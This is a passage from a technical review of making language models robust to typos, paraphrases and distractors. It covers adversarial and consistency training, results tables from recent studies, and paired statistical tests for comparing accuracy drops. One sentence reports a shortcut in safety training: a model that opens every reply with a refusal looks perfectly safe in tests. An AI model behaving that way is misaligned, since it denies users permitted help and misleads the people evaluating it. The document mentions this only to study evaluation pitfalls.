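Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, adapted this approach to paraphrases of users' requests. Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, perturbs the model's hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

They first measured how Llama-2-13b-chat responded to 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases. The paraphrase with the worst response tended to be further from the original in the model's hidden states than paraphrases were from one another. The further it was from the original, the more response quality tended to fall, though the correlation was modest (0.36). They concluded that training should cover paraphrases that are far from the original.

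The inner loop therefore makes the perturbation as large as possible without changing the loss much:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lvert J_{\delta} - J_0\rvert \le \varepsilon.$$

$J_0$ is the model's loss on the reference response without the perturbation, and $J_{\delta}$ is the loss with it. This method finds the largest perturbation that keeps the change in loss within a limit, whereas FreeLB maximises the loss over perturbations of limited size.

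To enforce the limit, the inner loop minimises $-\lVert\delta\rVert + \lambda(\lvert J_{\delta} - J_0\rvert - \varepsilon)$, adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ as it goes. Suppose the original loss is 0.50 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. A perturbation that raises the loss to 0.53 is within the limit, so $\lambda$ falls and the perturbation can grow. If the loss then reaches 0.60, $\lambda$ rises and pushes the perturbation back towards a lower loss. After a set number of rounds, the outer loop holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the model's parameters to lower $J_{\delta}$. Some examples skip both loops and go through ordinary fine-tuning.

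The limit on the loss is meant to preserve meaning. Fu and Barez reason that a true paraphrase rarely raises the loss by much, but this relies on the model's own loss to determine whether the meaning has changed. If changing the 6 to an 8 in the pencil problem hardly affects the model's loss on the answer 19, the limit would allow an equivalent change in the hidden states. It would also exclude the equivalent of a true paraphrase that sharply raises the loss, which is the kind of input that adversarial training is supposed to find.

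The training records suggest that the perturbations increased the loss only slightly. The penalty weight rises only when the increase in loss exceeds the limit $\varepsilon$. During the inner loop, the weight rose when $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 and fell when $\varepsilon$ was 0.10, so the typical increase was probably between those two values. Even an increase of 0.10 lowers the probability of each token in the response by only about 10% in relative terms. The method is adversarial training only in a loose sense, because it searches for distant inputs, and distance is only modestly correlated with difficulty.

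### Does a perturbed embedding match any real sentence?

A perturbed embedding almost never matches a token's embedding exactly, because a model has a fixed list of tokens and the perturbed embedding usually falls between theirs. It is harder to tell whether a perturbed hidden state matches real text, since some unknown sentence might produce nearly the same numbers. Fu and Barez didn't look for such a sentence.

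FreeLB's search can make changes that no edit to the text could produce, which Zhu and colleagues treat as an advantage, but it can also miss changes that a search over text would allow. Replacing one word with another may move its embedding much further than $\varepsilon$ allows. FreeLB also leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so it can't represent a distractor, a deleted word or most paraphrases. Zhu and colleagues describe their search as strictly stronger than a search over text, which would be true only if every permitted change to the text also fell within the budget.

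Embedding-space training can therefore protect a model against inputs that don't correspond to any text without protecting it against common variations in what users type. Altinisik and colleagues list the relationship between embedding perturbations and changes in text as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the only way to know whether this training helps with paraphrases or typos is to test the model on real ones.

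### Rewarding equal answers

Consistency training adds a penalty when a model responds differently to two versions of a question. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Its value depends on which set comes first, so developers often average the results from both orders.

A consistency penalty does not depend on which answer is correct. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images, to give matching answers to paraphrased yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. With only the consistency penalty, the model learned within one pass through the training data to answer "Yes" to every question. Accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, because "Yes"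 was correct for half of the 158 test questions.

This model would score perfectly on any measure of flips. Its robustness curve would be flat, and only its accuracy on unperturbed inputs, where the curve starts, would reveal the problem. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in safety training, where a model that opens every reply with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests.

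Sadanandan and Behzadan prevented the collapse by adding a term for accuracy:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') + D_{\text{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)\big] + \lambda\big[-\log p(y) - \log p'(y)\big].$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" under the original and paraphrased questions, and $y$ is the correct answer. They set $\lambda$ to 1. Three invented models show why the second term is necessary when half the correct answers are "Yes":

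| Model's behaviour | Consistency term | Accuracy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 on every question | 0 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Gives the right answer 0.9 in one wording and 0.4 in the other | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.67 |
| Gives the right answer 0.9 in both wordings | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A model that always answers "Yes" scores better on the consistency term alone than a model that is right in only one of the two wordings, and the same as a model that is right in both. On the combined loss, it scores worst of the three. After training with the combined loss, MedGemma-4B answered "Yes" to 76 of the 158 questions and "No" to 82, and its accuracy stayed close to the original.

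The accuracy term requires questions with known answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own majority vote instead. If more than half of the wordings of a question lead to the same answer, training treats that answer as correct for all of them. It also moves the model's predictions on wordings where it is less confident towards its predictions on the majority wordings where it is most confident. If no answer has a majority, training skips the question.

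Training toward the majority answer works only when that answer is right. If three of five wordings of the pencil problem lead to the correct answer, 19, training corrects the other two, but if three lead to 24, training spreads that mistake to all five. On three of the 11 datasets that Hejabi and colleagues tested with their main model, the majority answer was unreliable, and the model became more consistent without a clear gain in accuracy.

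Longer outputs need a finer comparison because an average can hide an important difference. Two summaries of a medical article might differ only in the dose of a drug. If nine of ten segments match and the tenth has a difference score of 0.8, the average is only 0.08. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, split each output into segments, pair the segments of the two outputs, and give extra weight to the pairs that differ most. They also keep the ordinary loss on the reference text, which discourages the model from writing the same summary for every article.

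### Choosing a training set-up

The perturbations in training should resemble the ones users will produce. Michel and colleagues found that training on unrestricted word swaps gave no protection against misspellings. Training on a variety of perturbations may help with ones the developer didn't foresee. Hejabi and colleagues found that training on more prompt formats generally helped in this way. To check for this benefit, the developer has to test the model on at least one kind of perturbation left out of training. The training data must also exclude the test questions and all their paraphrases, since a model can learn the answers from a paraphrase.

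Training on stronger perturbations isn't always worthwhile. When *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) compared one and two rounds of automatic paraphrasing in the training data for a detector of AI-written text, the second round added little. But a model trained only on mild perturbations may fail on stronger ones, as the image classifiers did when perturbations slightly exceeded the maximum strength used in training.

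An equal mixture of clean and perturbed examples is a reasonable starting point. Including clean examples limits the harm from faulty perturbations, and Fu and Barez got worse results when they removed ordinary fine-tuning. The best proportion of perturbed examples depends on how often real inputs are perturbed, so a developer should try several values and compare the full robustness curves.

Whether to renew the perturbations during training depends partly on who will check them. A search finds inputs that the current model gets wrong, but after enough updates the model may handle them well, so adversarial training on a fixed set gradually becomes augmentation. Michel and colleagues generated new perturbations at every step, but with about 220,000 French training sentences, nobody could check them all. The detector of hidden instructions was trained on rewrites that were generated once and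 reused, so people can audit them. Generating a new set after each pass through the data would be a compromise.

Altinisik and colleagues measured what these choices cost in computing time. They trained BERT to classify film reviews from the IMDB website, with four passes through the data for each method:

| Training method | Class | Minutes | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard | 79 | 1.0 |
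| Words replaced by a language model's suggestions | Augmentation | 113 | 1.4 |
| Translation into another language and back | Augmentation | 211 | 2.7 |
| Embedding-space search, two methods | Adversarial | 158–163 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Input-space search, three methods | Adversarial | 1,494–1,601 | 19–20 |

The paper's text says embedding-space training takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, but its figures show about twice as long. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) reports that FreeLB and SMART with $S$ search steps need $1+S$ times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. That would be four times the computation for the three steps that Altinisik and colleagues used, so the multiple probably varies with the software and the length of the texts.

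Consistency training without a search takes less compute, since it mainly requires running the model on both versions of each question. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a contest on logical reasoning, used FreeLB on a small model but switched to a KL consistency loss on a larger one to save time, after the two methods had scored the same. Sadanandan and Behzadan reduced the compute further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They trained about 0.1% as many parameters as the full model has, on 500 pairs of questions.

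Developers can also correct a model's outputs without retraining it. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, estimate how random perturbations shift a model's output scores on average, then subtract the shift. If typos lower the score for "Yes" by 0.5, the correction adds 0.5 back. A more flexible version fits an input-dependent correction with a single regression on clean and perturbed examples, without using their correct answers. The correction usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and the developer can control how much by adjusting a penalty in the regression.

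## How far training on perturbed inputs narrows the drop

Training on perturbed inputs can remove most of the drop in accuracy when the test uses the same kind of perturbation as the training. It helps less with other kinds, and sometimes not at all. Some studies overstate the benefit, because fine-tuning on ordinary examples of the same task would have narrowed the drop almost as much. Most of the recent evidence concerns perturbation augmentation, since few teams search for a language model's failures during training.

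### Training strength against test strength

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model, on 30,000 maths problems from their GSM-DC generator. They trained separate copies on problems with no distractors, light, medium or hard distraction, and a mixture of levels. For a two-step problem, "light" means at most two distractors and "hard" means at least five. The generator added distractors without checking which ones misled the model, so this is perturbation augmentation.

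The table gives step accuracy for problems of the lengths used in training (2 to 15 steps). Step accuracy counts a solution as correct only if every equation in it is right. For the model trained without distractors, the team published only the average over the three distractor levels.

| Distractors in training | Test: none | Light | Medium | Hard | Average with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
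| None | 82.0% | – | – | – | 35.9% |
| Light | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.6% | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 68.1% | 66.1% | 63.1% | 65.8% |
| Hard | 82.3% | 78.4% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 78.0% |
| Mixed | 78.1% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 69.9% | 73.2% |

Distractors lowered accuracy by an average of 46 points for the model trained without them and 4 points for the model trained on hard ones. Training on hard distractors therefore removed about nine-tenths of the drop, with no loss of clean accuracy. The model trained on light distractors had an even smaller average drop, 2.5 points, but it was less accurate than the model trained on hard ones in every column, so the size of the drop alone is not enough to choose between them.

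The 15-point drop in clean accuracy after light training is hard to explain, because the light training set is very similar to the one without distractors and contains no distractors at all for problems with more than ten steps. The team reports one result per training set, so a single poor training run could be responsible. They conclude that hard distractors are better for training than varied ones, but their evidence is a 5-point gap between two runs, which could also be due to chance. The 42-point gain from hard distractors is much too large to attribute to variation between runs.

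Distractor training did not teach the model to solve longer problems. On problems with 16 to 22 steps, the hard-trained model scored 19.9% without distractors and 18.6% with them, compared with 17.1% and 13.2% for the model trained without distractors.

The detector of AI-written text in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* gives a similar table for paraphrases. It sorts texts into four classes: human-written, lightly edited by AI, heavily rewritten by AI, and fully AI-written. The team ran the texts in the three AI classes through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, once or twice, and added the results to the training data with their original labels. This is also perturbation augmentation. These are the results for news articles, with GPT-4o as the AI writer:

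| Paraphrases in training | Test: originals | Originals and one round | Originals, one and two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 77.0% | 66.5% |
| One round | 98.6% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| One and two rounds | 96.4% | 94.0% | 92.4% |

The published percentages fit test sets of 359, 629 and 899 texts, each containing the one before it. If that is right, the last two columns mix paraphrases with originals and understate the effect of training. With the originals subtracted, the detector trained without paraphrases is 49% accurate on texts paraphrased once and 42% accurate on texts paraphrased twice. One round of paraphrases in training raises both figures to 90%. Adding a second round gives 91% and 89%, so it makes no real difference, even on texts paraphrased twice.

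The detector didn't need many paraphrases either. Training on a quarter of the one-round paraphrases raised its accuracy on the middle test set from 77.0% to 90.8%, more than three-quarters of the gain from using all of them.

Some of this gain may come from the detector learning to spot DIPPER's style rather than getting better at handling paraphrases in general. The team never paraphrased the human-written texts, so any trace of that style reveals that a text belongs to one of the AI classes.

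### The ordinary fine-tuning control

Both of these studies compare models trained on the same task with and without perturbations. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can be badly misleading. The researchers fine-tuned code-writing models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 30,000 programming instructions. They used perturbation augmentation, keeping one copy of the data unchanged and perturbing another with nine kinds of change, including typos, synonyms and changes of tense.

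The table averages results over six models on HumanEval, counting one twice because the team ran it at two numerical precisions. Pass@1 is the share of problems for which the model's program passes all the tests. "Relative degradation" is the study's name for the relative drop.

| Model | Pass@1, clean | Pass@1, perturbed | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
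| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning on perturbed data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Without the middle row, perturbed training would seem to have cut relative degradation by 70 points. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 65 of them.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training on perturbed inputs reduced the absolute drop in accuracy from 4.6 points to 3.1. Most of that 1.5-point reduction was not a gain in robustness, because 1.0 point came from lower accuracy on clean problems and only 0.5 from higher accuracy on perturbed ones. HumanEval had 161 problems in this test, so half a point is less than one problem per model.

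Relative degradation can improve while a model gets worse on perturbed inputs. When Liu and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B on word-level changes, its relative degradation on such changes was 3.5%, compared with 13.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its accuracy on the perturbed problems was also lower, at 16.5% compared with 18.4%. Relative degradation improved only because the gap in clean accuracy was larger, at 17.1% compared with 21.3%.

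The scores before fine-tuning are also suspicious. StarCoder-1B solved 15.3% of the clean problems but only 2.3% with character-level changes, 2.9% with word-level changes and 3.4% with sentence-level changes. Putting a description into the past tense shouldn't lower accuracy nearly as much as filling it with typos. A fault in the set-up, such as a change in the layout of the perturbed prompts, could affect all three tests alike, and fine-tuned models might be less sensitive to it.

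In GSM-DC, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning left a drop of 46 points. This is probably because every fact in a clean GSM-DC problem is needed for the solution, so training on these problems rewards a model for using everything it reads. Ordinary programming instructions already vary in wording, so they may give a model some practice with this variation.

### Training on paraphrases

Of the methods tested on paraphrases, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing is the most similar to adversarial training. Fu and Barez tested it on the 100 paraphrased requests from their earlier measurements. A judge model compared each response with GPT-4's response to the original request. The worst-case win rate counts only the least successful wording of each request.

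| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Paraphrase augmentation | Consistency training | Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.44% | 1.77% | 3.09% | 1.99% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01% | 1.64% | 1.00% | 1.59% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.04% | 2.50% | 1.36% | 4.01% |

Fu and Barez report gains of 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. With 100 requests, half a point is half a request. The 4-point gain comes from a test on only 40 requests, so it is fewer than two requests. Simpler methods did better on two of the three models, although the margin on Mistral-7B was tiny.

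A separate table lists Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing's worst-case win rate on Llama-3-8B as 4.98% rather than 1.99%. This 2.99-point difference is larger than the claimed gain on two of the three models. The method did not narrow the gap between Llama-3-8B's best and worst wordings, which was 45.8 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.8 points with the new method.

Choi's *RoParQ* reports larger improvements from training on perturbed inputs. Choi fine-tuned three models to restate a multiple-choice question, paraphrase it, and check that the answer stayed the same. The test uses a logarithmic score to measure how much a model's accuracy on each question varies across three wordings. Converted to percentage points, the average standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 22.0 to 16.2 on general knowledge and from 26.4 to 20.1 on maths.

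This comparison has no control model with ordinary fine-tuning, and the choice of questions favours the trained model. *RoParQ* includes only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent across wordings. Almost any change to that model would alter some of its answers and make it look more consistent on these questions. On general knowledge, the standard deviation fell by 5.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B but by only 2.0 for Mistral-7B and 0.7 for Qwen3-4B, as expected from this selection effect. On maths, Mistral-7B became slightly less consistent.

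Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train a paraphrase generator, rewarding it for wordings that kept a question's meaning but led Qwen2.5-3B to a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned a different model, Qwen3-8B, on the generator's paraphrases of factual questions from SimpleQuestions. This counts as perturbation augmentation because the paraphrases were not selected for making Qwen3-8B fail, although the generator came from an adversarial search.

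The test used up to eight paraphrases per question from each of four generators, three of which were not used in training. The team also left PopQA, a second set of factual questions, out of training. The table gives worst-case accuracy.

| Writer of the test paraphrases | SimpleQuestions, before | After | PopQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
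| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% | 18.7% | 7.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% | 19.1% | 9.2% | 12.9% |

The gains are about as large for generators not used in training as for the one that was, so the model didn't just learn one generator's style. Its answers also became less variable. On DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%, which halved the gap between best and worst cases.

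Yu and colleagues don't compare this model with one fine-tuned on the same questions in their original wording. Fine-tuning on these questions could also teach the model what SimpleQuestions answers usually look like, and answering in a more consistent style would by itself raise worst-case accuracy. The smaller gains on PopQA are consistent with this explanation. The results also omit accuracy on the original wording, which is the starting point of the robustness curve.

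### Perturbations left out of training

Training on one perturbation can leave a model vulnerable to a variation of it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of passages from SQuAD, and a model's partial-credit score fell from about 76 to 35. Training on passages with similar sentences raised the score to 70. When Jia and Liang moved the misleading sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers, the trained model scored 39. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few familiar false answers.

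The code models are a milder example. After training on character-level changes, StarCoder-1B solved 15.2% of problems with word-level changes and 16.6% with sentence-level changes, compared with 18.4% and 18.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on all the kinds of change together matched ordinary fine-tuning on these two tests and did better on character-level changes (16.6% compared with 14.3%). With 161 problems, differences of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence, but there is no sign here that training on character-level changes helps with word-level or sentence-level ones.

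The authorship detector's team tested transfer more directly with paraphrases by GPT-5.1, a model they hadn't used in training. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, after they added one round of DIPPER paraphrases to the training data. The DIPPER column comes from the same subtraction as before. About a quarter of the texts used for the last column are unaltered human writing.

| Texts and AI writer | Originals | DIPPER paraphrases | GPT-5.1 paraphrases |
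|---|---|---|---|
| News, GPT-4o | +0.6 | +41 | +24.8 |
| News, Claude | −0.6 | +64 | +32.3 |
| Short stories, GPT-4o | −2.5 | +18 | +1.9 |
| Short stories, Claude | −0.8 | +20 | +7.5 |
| Paper introductions, GPT-4o | −12.1 | +27 | −12.1 |
| Paper introductions, Claude | −7.0 | +69 | +22.6 |

Accuracy on the paraphraser used in training rose by at least 18 points in every row, but the effect on the new one ranged from a 32-point gain to a 12-point loss. The rows for paper introductions may partly reflect unstable training, because their test sets had only 199 originals each and training on a second round of paraphrases recovered most of the loss on originals with GPT-4o. Even without those rows, a good result with DIPPER is weak evidence of how the detector will handle another paraphraser.

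Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran the broadest recent test of transfer in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They studied retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which sort those passages; and reward models, which score chatbot responses. They trained each with several methods at weak, medium and strong settings. They then attacked the models by editing an irrelevant passage or a rejected response until it outscored the right one. In a separate attack, similar to a distractor test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and counted the attack as successful if the score went up.

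The table shows results for rerankers trained at medium strength. The three middle columns give the average number of edits the attack needed, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of inserted sentences that raised the score.

| Training method | Class | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | Standard | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
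| Typos and word edits | Augmentation | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | Adversarial | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | Adversarial | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | Augmentation | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| All four combined | Both | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Training on one kind of edit helped against other kinds of edit, but not against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but slightly reduced resistance to edits. The combined method did well on every test, although gradient-guided training was better against gradient-guided attacks.

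Stronger training widened this difference for rerankers. Tamber and colleagues found that rerankers trained more strongly on typos and word edits resisted such edits better (a rank correlation of 0.94), but inserted sentences also became somewhat more likely to succeed (a correlation of 0.32). For reward models, by contrast, training on inserted text also improved resistance to typos. Training on paraphrases gave little protection to any of the three types of model.

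None of the methods fully removed the weaknesses. After combined training, a search of up to 512 steps still found successful typos and word edits for 81% of the texts attacked in the reranker tests. The training mainly made failures harder to find, so a test with a smaller search budget would have shown much better protection.

### The cost in clean accuracy

In a 2022 study of models such as BERT, Altinisik and colleagues found that augmentation and input-space adversarial training made models more robust to altered text, while embedding-space adversarial training did more to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Researchers often expect a simpler trade-off for text, like the one Mądry and colleagues found with small photographs, where adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8 points.

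Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training caused little or no loss of performance on ordinary benchmarks. Combined training at medium strength raised the rerankers' average score from 61.5 to 62.4 and the retrievers' from 57.0 to 57.7, while the reward models' fell from 63.3 to 62.9. However, the team chose the medium strength because it gave the lowest error on clean validation data, and aimed for weak and strong settings that also beat the standard model there, which favours settings with no trade-off. The results therefore show that models can gain some robustness with almost no loss on ordinary benchmarks, but not that the same would hold for stronger training. For models that generate text, Tamber and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which adversarial training often reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

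The effects of augmentation also varied. Training on hard distractors did not lower the GSM-DC model's accuracy, while the detector lost up to 12 points on original texts. In *RoParQ*, Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent on maths, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. The other two models became more accurate on both subjects.

The proportion of perturbed examples may explain some of these differences. Liu and colleagues varied it from 0% to 100% and found that 50% to 70% best balanced clean accuracy against relative degradation. Higher proportions reduced relative degradation further but lowered accuracy overall. The proportion can't explain all the differences, since every problem in GSM-DC's hard training set had distractors.

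The break-even calculation for the invented Models A and B also applies to these results. For the code models, perturbed training lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on clean problems and raised it by 0.5 on perturbed ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about two-thirds of prompts are as badly perturbed as those in the test. For the detector of paper introductions written with GPT-4o, training on one round of paraphrases lowered accuracy by 12 points on originals and raised it by 27 on DIPPER paraphrases. The break-even share is about 31%, provided that users paraphrase with DIPPER. With GPT-5.1 as the paraphraser, accuracy fell on both kinds of text, so no share of paraphrased inputs would justify the training.

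## Deciding whether a gap between two models is real

Many of the gains from training on perturbed inputs are only a few percentage points, and chance, scoring errors or an unfair comparison could easily produce a gap that small. Suppose a developer tests a standard model and an adversarially trained one on the same 1,000 four-option questions, each in its original form and in one perturbed version. The figures for these two models are invented.

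| Model | Clean accuracy | Perturbed, first scoring | Perturbed, rescored | Drop, first scoring | Drop, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 72% | 77% | 18 points | 13 points |
| Adversarially trained | 86% | 78% | 79% | 8 points | 7 points |

At first, adversarial training seems to have reduced the drop by 10 points. Then the developer notices that the scoring program couldn't parse some of the replies. Hua and colleagues showed that rigid scoring can exaggerate sensitivity to prompts, so the developer has a model judge rescore all 4,000 replies with their sources hidden. The judge finds correct answers that the program missed, 50 from the standard model and 10 from the adversarially trained one, all on perturbed questions.

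Rescoring shrinks the gap between the two models' accuracy drops from 10 points to 6, so two-fifths of the original gap was scoring error. The adversarially trained model may have had fewer unreadable replies because its training examples showed it the expected answer format. The judge has to rescore the clean replies too, even though none of those scores changed here, because correcting only the perturbed scores could make both drops look too small.

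### McNemar's test for one model

McNemar's test checks whether a model's accuracy changed by more than chance would explain when the same questions were asked twice. These are the standard model's rescored results:

| | Perturbed version right | Perturbed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 740 | 160 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 70 |

Only the flips matter. If the perturbation had no effect on accuracy, a flip would be equally likely to go in either direction. With $a$ flips from right to wrong and $b$ from wrong to right, the test statistic is

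$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b} = \frac{(160-30)^2}{160+30} \approx 88.9.$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the standard model's drop is clearly real. For the adversarially trained model, 100 answers flip from right to wrong and 30 flip from wrong to right, which gives a value of 37.7, so its drop is real too.

The formula is an approximation that works poorly when there are few flips. With 9 flips to wrong and 2 to right, it gives a p-value of 0.035, which looks significant, but an exact test that treats each flip as a coin toss gives 0.065. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend the exact test in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They test only for a loss of accuracy, which halves the p-value when accuracy has fallen. A tester should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the results.

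A statistically significant drop can still be tiny. Kübler and colleagues stored part of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's working memory at lower precision and tested the model on about 20,000 questions. Its score fell by only 0.29 points, but the drop was significant under their main test.

### Why two separate tests don't answer the question

Both models in the example have a statistically significant drop in accuracy, but that doesn't show whether one drop is larger than the other. A significant drop in only one model wouldn't show that the two models differ, either.

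Cohen-Inger and colleagues ran McNemar's test on each model separately. On the questions that DeepSeek 3 rephrased, Gemma-2B and Qwen-3B both lost about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, with net losses of 104 and 97 correct answers out of about 14,000 questions. Only Gemma-2B's drop was significant. If 2,600 of each model's answers had flipped between correct and incorrect, the test statistics would be 4.2 and 3.6, on either side of the 3.84 threshold for significance. This difference in significance doesn't show that Qwen-3B is more robust.

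### Testing the difference between the drops

The developer needs a single test of the gap. For each question $i$, score every answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtract one model's drop from the other's:

$$D_i = \big(\text{clean}_i - \text{perturbed}_i\big)_{\text{standard}} - \big(\text{clean}_i - \text{perturbed}_i\big)_{\text{adversarially trained}}.$$

A question scores 1 if the standard model's answer goes from right to wrong after perturbation and the adversarially trained model's result doesn't change. It scores −1 if the roles are reversed, and 2 if the standard model goes from right to wrong while the adversarially trained model goes from wrong to right.

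| Value of $D_i$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 5 | 122 | 803 | 68 | 2 |

The average is 0.06, or 6 points. The standard deviation of $D_i$ is 0.463, so the standard error is

$$\frac{0.463}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.0146,$$

or about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from 3.1 to 8.9 points. Chance in the choice of questions is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

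*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this method to compare two models' scores, and it works equally well for their drops in accuracy. Treating the drops as independent would give a larger standard error, 1.7 points. The paired calculation is more precise because the two models tend to go from right to wrong on the same questions.

A bootstrap gives a similar interval without the formula. The developer draws 1,000 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, keeps all four scores for each question together, and calculates the gap. After repeating this thousands of times, the developer discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the gaps, and the range of the remaining gaps is the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for measures such as the difference between two relative drops.

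If a test has five perturbed versions of each of 1,000 questions, the 5,000 results are not independent. The developer should average the versions of each question first, or resample whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. Treating the results as independent can make the confidence interval far too narrow. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

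By Miller's sample-size formula, 1,000 questions with this much variation between them give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.1 points. Detecting a 2-point gap with the same chance would take about 4,200 questions.

### A smaller drop can come from a lower start

The 6-point gap has two parts:

$$(90-77)-(86-79) = (90-86)+(79-77) = 4+2.$$

Four points come from the adversarially trained model's lower clean accuracy, and two from its higher accuracy on perturbed questions. You can check each part with McNemar's test, this time comparing the two models on the same version of each question.

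| Questions | Only the standard model right | Only the adversarially trained model right | Test statistic | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 26 | 17.4 | 4 points lower (2.1 to 5.9) |
| Perturbed | 80 | 100 | 2.2 | 2 points higher (−0.6 to 4.6) |

The loss of clean accuracy is clearly real, but the gain on perturbed questions could be due to chance. The developer can claim that the adversarially trained model has a smaller drop, but not that it answers more perturbed questions correctly. The scoring error affected the second claim most, because it inflated the gain on perturbed questions from 2 points to 6.

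The perturbed result doesn't show that the models are equally accurate either, since the interval includes gains of more than 4 points. To claim that two accuracies are practically equal, the developer should decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions.

### How the scale changes the comparison

Besides absolute and relative drops, researchers use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer:

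$$\operatorname{logit}(A) = \ln\frac{A}{1-A}.$$

The standard model goes from 9 right answers per wrong answer to about 3.3, and the adversarially trained model from 6.1 to 3.8. Another measure, from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{perturbed accuracy} - c}{\text{clean accuracy} - c},$$

where $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, here 25%. The table gives the share lost, $100-R$. Its last two columns add a second invented pair, Models E and F, which both lose 5 points.

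| Measure of the drop | Standard (90% to 77%) | Adversarially trained (86% to 79%) | Model E (95% to 90%) | Model F (60% to 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 13 points | 7 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Relative | 14.4% | 8.1% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| Above-chance accuracy lost | 20.0% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Log-odds | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The adversarially trained model has the smaller drop on every measure. This must be true on any scale that rises with accuracy, because the standard model starts higher and ends lower. But the standard model ends lower by 2 points, a difference that could be chance.

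Whether Model E or Model F shows the larger drop depends on the scale. Their absolute drops are equal, Model F has the larger relative drop, and Model E has the larger drop in log-odds because its error rate doubled. A developer who cares about the number of extra wrong answers should use the absolute drop. Developers should choose the scale before seeing the results, because someone who tries every scale can often find one that favours the new model.

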